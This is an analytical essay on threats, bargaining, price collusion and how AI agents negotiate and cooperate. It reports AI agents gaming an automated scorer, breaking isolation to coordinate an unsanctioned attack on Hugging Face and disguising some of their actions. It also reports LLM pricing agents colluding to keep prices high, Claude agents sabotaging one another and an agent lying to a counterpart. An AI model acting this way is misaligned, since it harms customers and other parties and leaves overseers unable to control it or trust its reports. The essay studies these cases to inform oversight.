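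A policy of refusing to give in to threats deters only people who know about it and would rather not carry out their threats. It doesn't deter an enemy who enjoys the harm, or one who has already committed himself to carrying out the threat. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (Mellon, Bergen and Sterman, 2017) examined kidnappings of Westerners and found no clear sign that refusing to pay protected a country's citizens from kidnapping, but hostages from countries that refused were more likely to die. Kidnappers often take whoever is available, so refusal could still deter threateners who can choose their victims carefully.

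Refusing all threats also requires knowing which demands are threats. If Aliceland and Bobbesia each believe the desert is rightfully theirs, each will see the other's demand for it as a threat. If both countries never give in to threats, they will fight and get −3 each. In such a dispute, refusing all threats is another way of committing early to stand firm.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested a more graded response, which is to accept unfair terms just rarely enough that the other side gains nothing by demanding them. If Bobbesia thinks an even split is fair and Aliceland demands 60%, Bobbesia would accept slightly less than five times in six. Aliceland would then get a little under 50% on average, so it does no better than if it had asked for half. If Aliceland demanded 51%, Bobbesia would refuse only about one time in 50. Small disagreements about fairness would rarely lead to war, and Aliceland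 would still gain nothing from large demands. But the response works only if Aliceland knows about it before committing and Bobbesia is willing to carry out a refusal that hurts both countries.

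## Agreements that harm people outside them

An agreement that both parties prefer to conflict can still make other people worse off. If two shopkeepers stop undercutting each other, both gain and their customers pay higher prices. The deal is a Pareto improvement for the shopkeepers, but that judgment counts only their own payoffs and doesn't settle what they owe to everyone else.

### Whose losses count

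Suppose a third club, for the editor Nano, also comes to the fair. If Emacs and Vi agree to share a large stall, it might attract six students who would otherwise have joined Nano. If they agree to take Nano's table, Nano might lose the same six students. One view is that outsiders' losses count against a deal only when the deal infringes their rights, so Emacs and Vi wrong Nano by taking its table but not by running a better stall. The other view is that losses always count, though larger gains can outweigh them.

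The rights view allows for the fact that almost any agreement disappoints somebody. When values conflict, people may even count the way others live as a loss to themselves. If such losses counted against an agreement, Carlsmith's "meddling preferences" would weigh against every deal. Ord describes websites that helped Americans swap votes in the 2000 presidential election. A Ralph Nader supporter in a swing state would vote for Al Gore, and in return a Gore supporter in a safe state would vote for Nader. George W. Bush's supporters had reason to dislike this, but the swappers took nothing that belonged to them. A federal appeals court later held that the First Amendment protects such swaps if they are honest and no money changes hands.

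Price-fixing is harder for the rights view to explain. Two sellers acting separately may each charge $10, so it is unclear whose right they infringe by agreeing to charge $10. A defender can reply that customers have a right to sellers who set their prices independently. But the obvious reason to recognise that right is that customers lose when sellers coordinate, so those losses must matter even before we recognise the right.

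People who think losses always count have to explain why a new bakery should be allowed to put an old one out of business. They can answer that the new bakery's customers usually gain more than the old baker loses, whereas price-fixing usually takes more from customers than it gives to sellers. But the same reasoning would let Emacs and Vi take Nano's table if they gained more than Nano lost. It therefore makes sense to count every loss and also to treat some rights as limits on what the parties may do for gain.

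Ord accepts that a moral trade can make things worse by outsiders' moral views. If this happened often enough, the harm could outweigh the benefits of moral trade. He thinks this is unlikely if people of all views take part, because most trades also please many outsiders. Victoria and Paul's deal, for example, should please other vegetarians and other people who care about poverty. His argument is less reassuring about any groups that rarely trade because they have little to offer, and about animals, which can't trade at all.

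A trade could also make things worse according to the correct moral theory, even if nobody holds that theory. Ord thinks that people's views probably cluster near the truth. He argues that if they tended away from the truth, moral education and strength of will would make things worse too, so it would be odd to blame trade in particular. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that trade is safe. People who ignored the interests of slaves made many bargains that satisfied every party and made slavery more secure.

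### How prices stay high without an agreement

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market in which four firms sell similar products that each cost 1 unit of money to make. Competing firms would charge 1.33, while a single owner of all four would charge 2.05. The higher price raises the firms' combined profit by 0.48 a period. By Lee's demand formula, customers lose 0.66, of which 0.55 is the extra they pay for what they still buy and 0.11 comes from buying less.

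Each firm is tempted to undercut the others, because one that drops its price to 1.50 while the rest stay at 2.05 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. Each rival's profit falls to 0.08. If the rivals respond by charging competitive prices from then on, every firm earns about 0.08 afterwards. Under the condition for repeated games, δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), deterring this cut requires a δ of about 0.54. Software that resets prices every day or hour easily meets that requirement, because the next period comes so soon. The firms can keep prices high without promising each other anything, as long as each expects a price cut to start a price war.

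Simulations suggested that pricing programs could learn to collude by themselves. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three colleagues reported that programs using Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much profit each price will eventually bring, settled on prices above the competitive level. When one program cut its price, the other punished it by cutting its own, then gradually returned to the high price. Later researchers argued that some such results arose because the programs had explored too few alternatives, and others found that the outcome depends on how the program learns.

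In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard pricing programs in every combination, in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. After ten million periods, prices had become competitive in 20 of the 21 pairings without a program called UCB and in 5 of the 7 with it. These older algorithms therefore usually end up competing in this market, though some pairings took hundreds of thousands of periods to do so.

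Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that in German areas with two competing petrol stations, profit margins rose after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. They had to infer from pricing patterns which stations used the software, so the finding is suggestive but not conclusive.

### Language models that set prices

A firm can use a language model without the long training that Q-learning needs. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. It didn't know the demand formula and couldn't send messages. The researchers prompted the agents to pursue long-run profit and didn't suggest coordinating.

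The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92. In 21 runs with a prompt that mentioned the extra sales from undercutting, prices averaged 1.69. In another 21 runs, the prompt instead repeated the importance of profit. Prices were substantially higher, and total profits came close to the monopoly level. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test of the second prompt with GPT-5.2, and prices averaged 1.79.

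To find out why, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This increased the price the agent set by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Reasoning about price wars therefore affects prices, but it may explain only a small part of the result, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war.

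In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used the open model DeepSeek-R1 to test whether high prices persist when sellers differ. They instructed "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long horizon.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on rivals' prices | 7% |
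| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Two patient agents, on a larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

These results suggest that customers are safer when there are many sellers, or when sellers have different aims and data, but Lee's results are less encouraging. Lee set up markets of four sellers using the cheapest models from four developers, and ran each combination 20 times for 200 periods. Four Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly, four Gemini agents 72% and four DeepSeek agents 24%. Four GPT agents captured none, but only because their prices drifted above the monopoly level. On average, markets that mixed models were not significantly less collusive than markets with a single model.

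Gemini tended to set the highest price, while Claude and DeepSeek charged slightly less and earned more. A law that punished whoever raised the price first would miss the firms that profited most.

Whether agents can keep prices high also depends on what information they see and how they set prices. Bichler and colleagues found that agents could sustain high prices when they chose one price each period after seeing the full price history, including their rivals' prices. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits, and only occasionally chose a range of prices to draw from, moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other.

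Agents can also divide up a market. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes a game in which two firms chose how much of two products to make. According to Lee's account, each firm withdrew from the product that the other could make more cheaply. This reduces competition but also lowers production costs, so the harm to customers is less certain than with a plain price rise.

All these markets are simplified, and no human manager could step in. They show that models can keep prices high without talking to each other, but not how often this happens in real shops.

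### What competition law prohibits

In the United States, the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits a "contract, combination … or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. The Supreme Court held in *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954) that parallel behaviour alone does not prove an agreement. Plaintiffs need further evidence, such as messages between rivals or behaviour that would make no sense for a firm acting alone. European Union law also covers "concerted practices", which can fall short of an agreement, but it lets firms adapt to what they see their rivals doing.

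A collusion case is easier to bring when competitors share an intermediary. *Eturas* (2016) concerned a booking system that sent travel agencies a message saying it would cap their discounts. The EU's highest court held that agencies could be liable if they knew of the message and did not distance themselves from it. The US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommended rents to landlords, targeted information sharing between competitors. Keppo and colleagues interpret their own result for agents with unequal data as support for that approach.

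Two agents that only watch each other's prices probably fall outside these rules. The lawyer Donald Turner argued in 1962 that a court can't sensibly order a firm to ignore how its rivals will react. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that sellers who keep prices high through mutual understanding choose to do so, and that the law can punish that choice. But a merchant who hands pricing to a language model may not have made that choice. ChatGPT answered no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers.

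Software does weaken Turner's objection in another way. The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law prohibit certain kinds of pricing program, so that authorities would not have to look for an agreement. An authority could run a firm's program, feed it a rival's price cut and see whether it retaliates. The authority would have to test the program as the firm uses it, because how programs were deployed made such a difference in Bichler and colleagues' markets.

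### Agents that cooperate against instructions

The pricing agents earned profits for their principals and harmed customers. Agents can also cooperate in ways their principals have forbidden. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models were running with reduced safeguards and also compromised parts of its own research systems.

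METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. These agents looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the group. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assignment.

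These agents divided up work and made sacrifices for a shared project without a contract or payment. But they were all trying to pass the same kind of test and came from one company, so the incident is weak evidence about agents with conflicting values. It is much stronger evidence that a plan to keep agents apart can fail. METR's details are less certain than its main findings, because three investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the records.

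OpenAI had good reason to stop its agents and could change their tools and training. A firm whose pricing agents keep prices high has no such reason, so its customers need someone else to protect them.

### Why the same abilities serve both

The exclusion that Dafoe and colleagues warn about is hard to remove because cooperation depends on some exclusion. A program that helps only those that will help back has to refuse cheats. The exact-match program, which helps only identical copies of itself, also refuses programs that would help back but are written differently. Members of a group using it could trade only with each other, even if they wished outsiders no harm.

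The methods for keeping agreements also work when the agreement is harmful. The same kind of threat that holds a lawful agreement together can keep a cartel's prices high. Until now, lawful agreements have had an advantage because courts enforce a contract to deliver tables but not one to fix prices. Cartel members have to rely on trust and punishment, and cartels often collapse when someone cheats. Programs that read each other, or contracts that pay out automatically, could enforce both kinds of agreement equally well. They might therefore help cartels more than lawful partners, who could already go to court.

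### Inspection, limits and a voice for outsiders

One answer is to let someone inspect what agents agree to. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested a system with published rules, a log that nobody can alter, and enforcement while the agents are running. In a game like the one with two products, agents colluded less under this system than with no rules or with only a prompt prohibiting collusion. Lee reports that each condition had 90 runs and that the prompt alone did not reduce collusion.

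Inspection takes a lot of work, as METR's 70,000 messages show, and agents may tamper with the evidence. METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Inspectors may also discover secrets that the parties have good reason to keep. When sellers merely react to each other's prices, there are no messages to read, so an inspector has to test the programs.

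Rival sellers who published their pricing code might find it easier to keep prices high, because programs that can read each other's code can cooperate even in a game played only once. Fish and colleagues cite a law firm that advises clients not to disclose their pricing algorithms publicly, because regulators might treat disclosure as a form of communication. Showing the code to a regulator but not to competitors would be safer.

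Another answer is to limit what agents may agree to or do. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated Fish and colleagues' experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and compared three remedies. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Expected damages that grew with the overcharge brought prices close to that level, and an active new competitor lowered them further. The study used one model and a small budget, but, as in *Institutional AI*, changing the payoffs worked better than telling agents not to collude.

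To award damages, a court has to estimate what the competitive price would have been, and the damages have to be large enough to deter the firms. In Lee's market, the four firms gain 0.48 a period and overcharge customers by 0.55. If they only had to repay the overcharge, they would have to be caught at least 87% of the time to be deterred. With the triple damages available in US private suits, 29% would be enough. But firms owe damages only if the law treats what they did as an offence.

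Limits on agreements can also block those that help other outsiders. In 2015 the Dutch competition authority, applying a rule that protects customers from cartels, objected to a plan by supermarkets and poultry producers to sell only chicken raised to a higher welfare standard. It estimated that the improvements would add €1.46 a kilo to the cost but were worth only 82 cents to shoppers. It counted the birds' welfare only to the extent that shoppers would pay for it.

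A third answer is to give those affected a say. If 20 outsiders each had a veto and an independent 5% chance of objecting, only 36% of deals would go through. Some outsiders would also object just to be paid to withdraw. A right to compensation is more practical. The four sellers would gain 0.48 from fixing prices but owe their customers 0.66, so price fixing would be unprofitable. If a deal's gains exceeded the losses to outsiders, the parties could pay compensation and still benefit.

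But compensation requires someone to find the people affected and measure their losses, and claimants have reason to exaggerate. The new bakery would also owe money to the old one unless the rules restricted which losses qualify. Compensation suits a few identifiable neighbours better than millions of shoppers, who are easier to protect with limits and penalties. Animals and future people need someone to represent them, and some parties may dispute their right to a representative, as a fur farmer probably would for his mink.

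## AI agents built by different developers

Suppose the Emacs and Vi clubs each send an AI agent to the fair. The agents come from different companies, and each does exactly what its own club wants, without miscalculating. Both agents go to the booths, and the clubs still get only 15 signups each when they could have had 20 each.

In an interview with Filan, Caspar Oesterheld described the central problem of cooperative AI as one in which two companies or two governments each build an AI system, and the systems meet in a situation that allows both cooperation and conflict. His simplest example for governments is an existing dispute, such as a territorial one in which a state threatens to use nuclear weapons, but with AI systems making some of the decisions.

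### Why loyal and capable agents can still fight

Filan asked whether a developer could build a very intelligent AI that does what its principal wants, and let it work out how to cooperate. Oesterheld expects such an AI to be at least as good as people at well-defined problems, like finding the good equilibria of a three-player game. But he thinks many of the questions he works on are conceptual, and that it's harder to rely on an AI to answer those correctly. He also argues that a skilled AI can still end up in a bad equilibrium. Training may mostly teach an agent to respond well to its surroundings, and if the other club is going to its booth, the best response is to do the same.

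Filan also objected that real parties would talk and set up some form of enforcement, so they would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma. Oesterheld mostly agreed, but pointed out that enforcement creates many equilibria where there was only one. In a symmetric game, the agents can choose the obvious equilibrium. In other games, the principals may prefer different equilibria, and each loyal agent will push for its own principal's favorite.

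People often settle coordination problems by custom. In Oesterheld's example, two pedestrians walking towards each other may both keep right because cars do. People have had a very long time to develop customs, and those that failed have tended to die out. Agents from two firms may meet for the first time without any shared custom. If each picks a side at random, and picks again whenever they block each other, they have a one-in-eight chance of still being stuck after three attempts. This is a minor nuisance on a pavement, but a second attempt may not be possible in a higher-stakes encounter, such as one between two armies.

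### Conflicts from aims and conflicts from training

Two agents may clash because their principals want different things or because their developers trained them differently. Suppose a developer trains its agent to give the other side's signups a weight of v, whatever its own club thinks of them. If the club's hostility is w, the agent behaves like a club whose hostility is w − v. An agent with v = 0.5 working for a club with w = 0.5 therefore acts like an agent with v = 0 working for an indifferent club (w = 0).

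Vi can't tell these two agents apart by watching them, but the difference matters if it wants to change how they behave. Better terms might win over a hostile club, but they won't change how a developer trains its agents, which also affects all of the developer's other clients.

One way to separate the two causes is to keep the model fixed and vary the instructions. The Space Lab's *Anthropic Claude AI Agents Started a Turf War and Sabotaged Each Other* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic did this. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite a shared Python program in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Over four hours, they went from undoing each other's work to disabling each other's accounts, killing each other's processes and planting malicious code that seemed to come from another agent.

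The agents had the same training, so their different goals must have come from their instructions. Training may still have affected how they fought and how they stopped. In some runs, agents realised that their instructions were incompatible, removed the malicious code, apologised and asked for a human to step in. One model, Claude Mythos 5, ended 98% of the tested conflicts in a truce. But the agents still need someone to decide which language to use after a truce. A company that owns the program can do that, but there is no higher authority to settle a dispute between two rival governments.

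According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents already work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with defined inputs and outputs. They have more trouble when the other agents are long-lived peers with their own goals and there is no clear hierarchy.

### What a developer has to decide

A developer whose agents bargain for people has to decide how far an agent should favour its user, how honest it must be with the other side, when it must consult its user, and how far it should trust another firm's agent. The documents that developers publish about how their models should behave answer some of these questions.

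Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude models loyalty on that of a conscientious professional, who works for a client but doesn't harm or deceive other people on the client's behalf. The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank instructions, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the business that built the product, then the user's. The other side in a negotiation isn't in this ranking, so it has to rely on OpenAI's general rules against helping people do harm.

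Anthropic asks Claude not to lie to anyone it deals with, but lets it withhold information. A Claude agent acting for Paul could therefore ask for a donation of $517 and refuse to discuss his minimum, but it couldn't falsely claim that $517 was his minimum. OpenAI words its rule against lying mainly as a duty not to mislead the user, so it is less clear what an agent may tell the other side about its user's limits.

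OpenAI and Anthropic both want their agents to avoid needless interruptions and to take care before doing something they can't undo. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agreeing the limits in advance, including which side effects the user will accept and when the agent must stop for approval. Anthropic leaves more to Claude's judgement.

Under both documents, an agent should treat instructions from the other side's agent as information, not as orders. This is the right defence against planted instructions like those in Vaccaro and colleagues' tournament, if the agent sticks to it. The rule doesn't settle how far to believe a factual claim, such as "my client has a better offer". Anthropic asks Claude to show reasonable good faith towards the agents it works with, and to adjust as it sees how they behave.

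Ao and Wu briefly compare the limits that other developers set. Google lets businesses that use its Gemini models adjust the filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content, but always blocks certain core harms. xAI emphasises the user's control, within legal and safety limits. Content filters give the other side in a negotiation little protection, since a polite lie about a price would probably pass through them.

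Anthropic seems to regard its own answers as incomplete. The Financial Times reported in *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (October 2026) that the company was asking law firms how lawyers represent a client while respecting a fair outcome. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic is working on what it calls "negotiating norms", and is considering how often an agent should consult its user and how an agent can judge whether other AI systems are reliable without growing ever more suspicious. The Insider adds that the company is studying how insistent agents should be. The Financial Times report relies on two people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment.

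### Project Deal

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded on behalf of 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then advertised, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without consulting their users. Anthropic says this isn't how it thinks people should deploy agents in the real world.

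The researchers ran four copies of the market. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Participants took a survey before learning which market was real and how the markets differed.

In the real market, where everyone had Opus, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. When Opus sold an item in one mixed market and Haiku sold it in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. One person's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

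A second estimate used all 782 deals in the four markets. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. An item would cost about $5 more when Opus sold it to Haiku than when Haiku sold it to Opus, a quarter of the average price of $20.05. The agents chose their own deals, so these figures may overstate Opus's skill at haggling if it was also better at finding good opportunities.

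Participants hardly noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. These people could compare two sets of results. Someone who uses one agent in a real market sees only one result, so they are even less likely to notice a bad one.

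The fairness ratings don't show that the gains were evenly divided. Suppose the bike's owner would have accepted as little as $30 and the buyer would have paid up to $70. Both are better off with a sale at either $38 or $65, and either price may look fair to someone who doesn't know the other party's limit.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but they had also set their asking prices about $26 higher on average. After accounting for the higher asking prices, the researchers found no significant effect.

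### The book exchange

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (published September 2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, told Claude what they liked to read, and had an agent trade for them. Anthropic then reran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions. According to the French technology site Clubic, 201 employees took part. Half the agents had instructions to be ruthless. The other half were also told to make sure everyone went home with a book, and they accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often.

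Ruthless agents scored only 0.02 points higher than the more considerate ones on a scale from 0 to 1, according to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*. Agents on Opus scored 0.12 points higher than agents on Haiku. If the two effects are additive, a considerate agent on Opus would outscore a ruthless one on Haiku by 0.10 points.

The scores depend on Claude's ranking of the books for each person, which may differ from the person's. Participants also ranked ten books themselves, and the agent's ranking agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat, though guessing would get 50%. A strong agent can therefore bargain well for a book the person doesn't want. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because agents knew too little about the people they represented. In Project Deal, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical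 to the one he already had.

The 61% gives a rough idea of when an agent should ask its user. Suppose it is choosing between two books, and the better one is worth $5 more to her. If it doesn't ask, it chooses wrongly 39% of the time, and she loses $1.95 on average. It should ask if she would pay less than that to avoid the interruption. The real loss is probably smaller, because an agent is most likely to confuse books that she likes about equally. If the choice were between two flats, an agent this unsure should almost always ask, because she could lose much more from a wrong choice.

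### What one developer's agents can't show

Anthropic built every agent in both trials, so the results don't show how agents from different firms would deal with each other. After one employee told Claude to buy a gift for itself, it chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3, and the seller's agent expressed delight that they were going to "a fellow Claude". Agents with the same training may share a sense of what is polite, fair or dishonest that an agent from another firm may not have.

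Cooperation was also easy in the trials. The volunteers were colleagues who had to meet afterwards to hand over the goods, and Anthropic didn't try to make the market very competitive. The participants disagreed about prices, but nobody objected to anyone else's aims in the trade.

Even in this friendly market, an agent told the other side something false. While arranging for someone to spend a day with a dog, it said its reply was slow because it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects it was playing the role of a human online. The excuse was harmless, but it shows why another firm would want more than a published document before relying on an agent's word.

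Tests that pair models from different firms, such as *CoopEval* and the contract game with coloured squares, have mostly used abstract games in which the models had no human clients whose wishes they had to discover and serve. A better test would have each firm's agent represent each side of the same real dispute in turn. If a side made the same demands whichever agent represented it, the conflict would come mainly from the clients' aims. If the demands changed with the agent, the developers' training would be a more likely cause.

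### Stronger agents for those who can pay

The advantage of a stronger model matters more if only some people can afford one. Clubic reports that OpenAI reserves its personal agents, called dots, for subscribers to two of ChatGPT's paid plans, and that Meta charges for use of its Muse model beyond a free limit. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the study of negotiating agents, thinks agents could give expert help to people who could never afford a negotiator. She also warns that they could widen inequalities in bargaining power if the richest people get the best ones first.

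Much of a stronger agent's gain is someone else's loss. If Opus gets $2.68 more for a used bike, the buyer pays $2.68 more. Buying a stronger agent can therefore itself be a prisoner's dilemma, because if both sides upgrade, the gains and losses nearly cancel and each has paid for a better model to end up about where they started.

The two extra deals per person may not have been a gain for the whole market either. The four markets averaged about 196 deals each, and the real one, with Opus agents on both sides, had 186, so there is no sign that stronger agents led to more trade overall. Opus agents may have won some deals that would otherwise have gone to people with Haiku agents.

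A person with a weak agent could deal only at posted prices, which leave less for a stronger agent to win. Two people could agree to use the same model, or a consumer group could offer a good agent to its members. But people have little reason to try any of these if they don't know they are losing.

### What agents from different firms need

Agents from different firms first need a way to talk to each other. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents built by different companies exchange information and coordinate tasks (Exame, 2026). Each agent must provide an "Agent Card" with its identity, provider, version, capabilities and security requirements. Ao and Wu point out that the card doesn't yet certify any limits on the agent's behaviour. Naming the version warns someone with a weak agent that they face a stronger one, but it also shows the stronger agent that they are easy to exploit.

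A card is an unverified claim until somebody vouches for it. The provider could sign it, and Vi's agent could check the signature against the provider's published key. The card would also have to be tied to the Emacs club, because Vi can't tell from the provider's name alone whom to hold responsible if the club's agent breaks a deal.

Vi also needs to know that the club authorised its agent to make the deal. Anthropic has considered having users sign a document that states the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Clubic compares this to the mandate in French law, which lets one person act in another's name, but only within the powers they were given. The comparison is imperfect because an AI agent isn't a legal person, but the document could still show what the user agreed to.

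A mandate can reveal too much. If Victoria authorises her agent to give up to $600 a year and Paul's agent can read this, Paul's agent will ask for $600. She could have a trusted service hold the mandate and confirm only whether a proposed deal is within it. But if Paul's agent could ask about any amount, it could halve the range with each question and find a limit between $0 and $1,000 to within a dollar in ten questions. The service should therefore answer only about terms that Victoria's agent has already accepted.

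If the two sides later disagree about what their agents agreed to, someone other than the developers should settle the dispute, since either developer's product may be at fault. Both agents could sign the final terms and a record of their messages so that neither firm could alter them later. Competitors already share a procedure for disputes in payment card networks. A shop and its customer may use different banks, but both banks have accepted the network's rules for deciding when a customer gets money back.

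Card networks can make a bank pay because the bank wants to stay in the network. Governments in a territorial dispute have no such reason to obey a ruling unless they have already tied something they value to the outcome, as Iran did when it funded an account for the tribunal for claims between it and the United States.

### Common norms and competition between developers

Human professions offer models for shared norms. According to Realtid, Anthropic's report on the book exchange notes that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for their clients, and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, and a test of whether they have understood their clients.

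A law firm generally can't represent both sides in the same negotiation, but Claude represented the buyer and the seller in every one of Anthropic's deals. A popular developer's agents will often meet each other in real markets too. The comparison with lawyers suggests requiring the developer to show that the two agents don't share their clients' secrets, and that it doesn't favour the client who pays for a better plan.

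Competition may make it hard for developers to keep such norms. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect firms to compete to design, deploy and make money from agents that act for people in markets, and expect demand to depend partly on the agents' quality. Suppose some developers train "considerate" agents, which give the other side enough weight to help with logistics at every fair, while others train purely loyal agents, which care only about their own clients. A loyal agent always gets its club 5 more signups than a considerate one would, so clubs that choose by results will leave the considerate developers, even though the clubs would all do better if every developer kept the norm.

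Developers can avoid this by having their agents help only agents that follow the same norm, and otherwise go to the booth. These agents must recognise each other as reliably as Gauthier's constrained maximisers do, but certification could make this easier.

The book exchange suggests that the pressure to train ruthless agents may be weaker than in this game. Ruthlessness gained only 0.02 points there, so a developer could attract more customers by improving its model than by making it less considerate. But this might not hold between firms, or where the stakes are higher.

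Common norms can also restrict competition that benefits users. If the leading developers agreed that their agents should not press for discounts, shops would gain at shoppers' expense. Clubic reports that several companies told the French competition authority they feared collusion if agents negotiated prices with each other. In July 2026 the authority called for open standards for agent commerce, so that no dominant company could dictate the rules. Norms against deception and breach of contract threaten competition much less than norms about how hard to bargain.

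### Moral limits and obedience to the user

Developers could build agents that do anything legal their users want, or agents that keep to certain moral limits whatever the user says. Obedience is appealing when people disagree about values. Rebecca and Christopher, for example, would both have reason to distrust an agent whose developer had strong views on guns. A developer with millions of users could influence many public disputes by making its agents push slightly less hard for one side. An agent that gives weight to the other side without telling its user also doesn't represent that user as faithfully as the user thinks.

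But obedient agents make it easier for people to delegate wrongdoing. Ao and Wu cite experiments in which people requested more dishonest behaviour when they could give a machine a general goal than when they had to specify each action. The machine agents were also much more likely than human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions. An employee told to cheat a tenant may refuse, whereas an obedient agent would comply.

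Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems with fewer moral limits may have a competitive advantage, because they can behave well when it is useful and still take profitable actions that other systems rule out. Ao and Wu answer that a limit also changes how others respond, since they can rely on an agent that can't cheat.

That answer works best for limits on how an agent deals with others, such as bans on lying about facts, planting instructions in messages or threatening to hurt people. Rebecca and Christopher can both accept these limits without agreeing about guns, because each benefits when the other's agent follows them. Limits on which aims an agent may serve are more controversial. A developer that refuses to let its agents represent fur farmers has sided against them, but the farmers' opponents would think that a developer that accepts them as clients has taken a side too.

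Some limits on agents' aims are still necessary, because an honest agent could negotiate the sale of a slave without lying. Developers should keep these limits few, reserve them for grave harm, and publish them so that users know what an agent will refuse before they rely on it. Ao and Wu describe both OpenAI and Anthropic as combining fixed rules with behaviour that users or businesses can adjust, which is roughly this arrangement.

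Publishing an agent's limits addresses the complaint that it deceives its user, but people with bad aims will then know to look for another developer. Only a law that applies to every developer can stop them from finding one without such limits, and that law can't bind a foreign government that builds its own military AI. A rival government would have to negotiate the limits in a treaty, and would want to inspect the system before relying on them.
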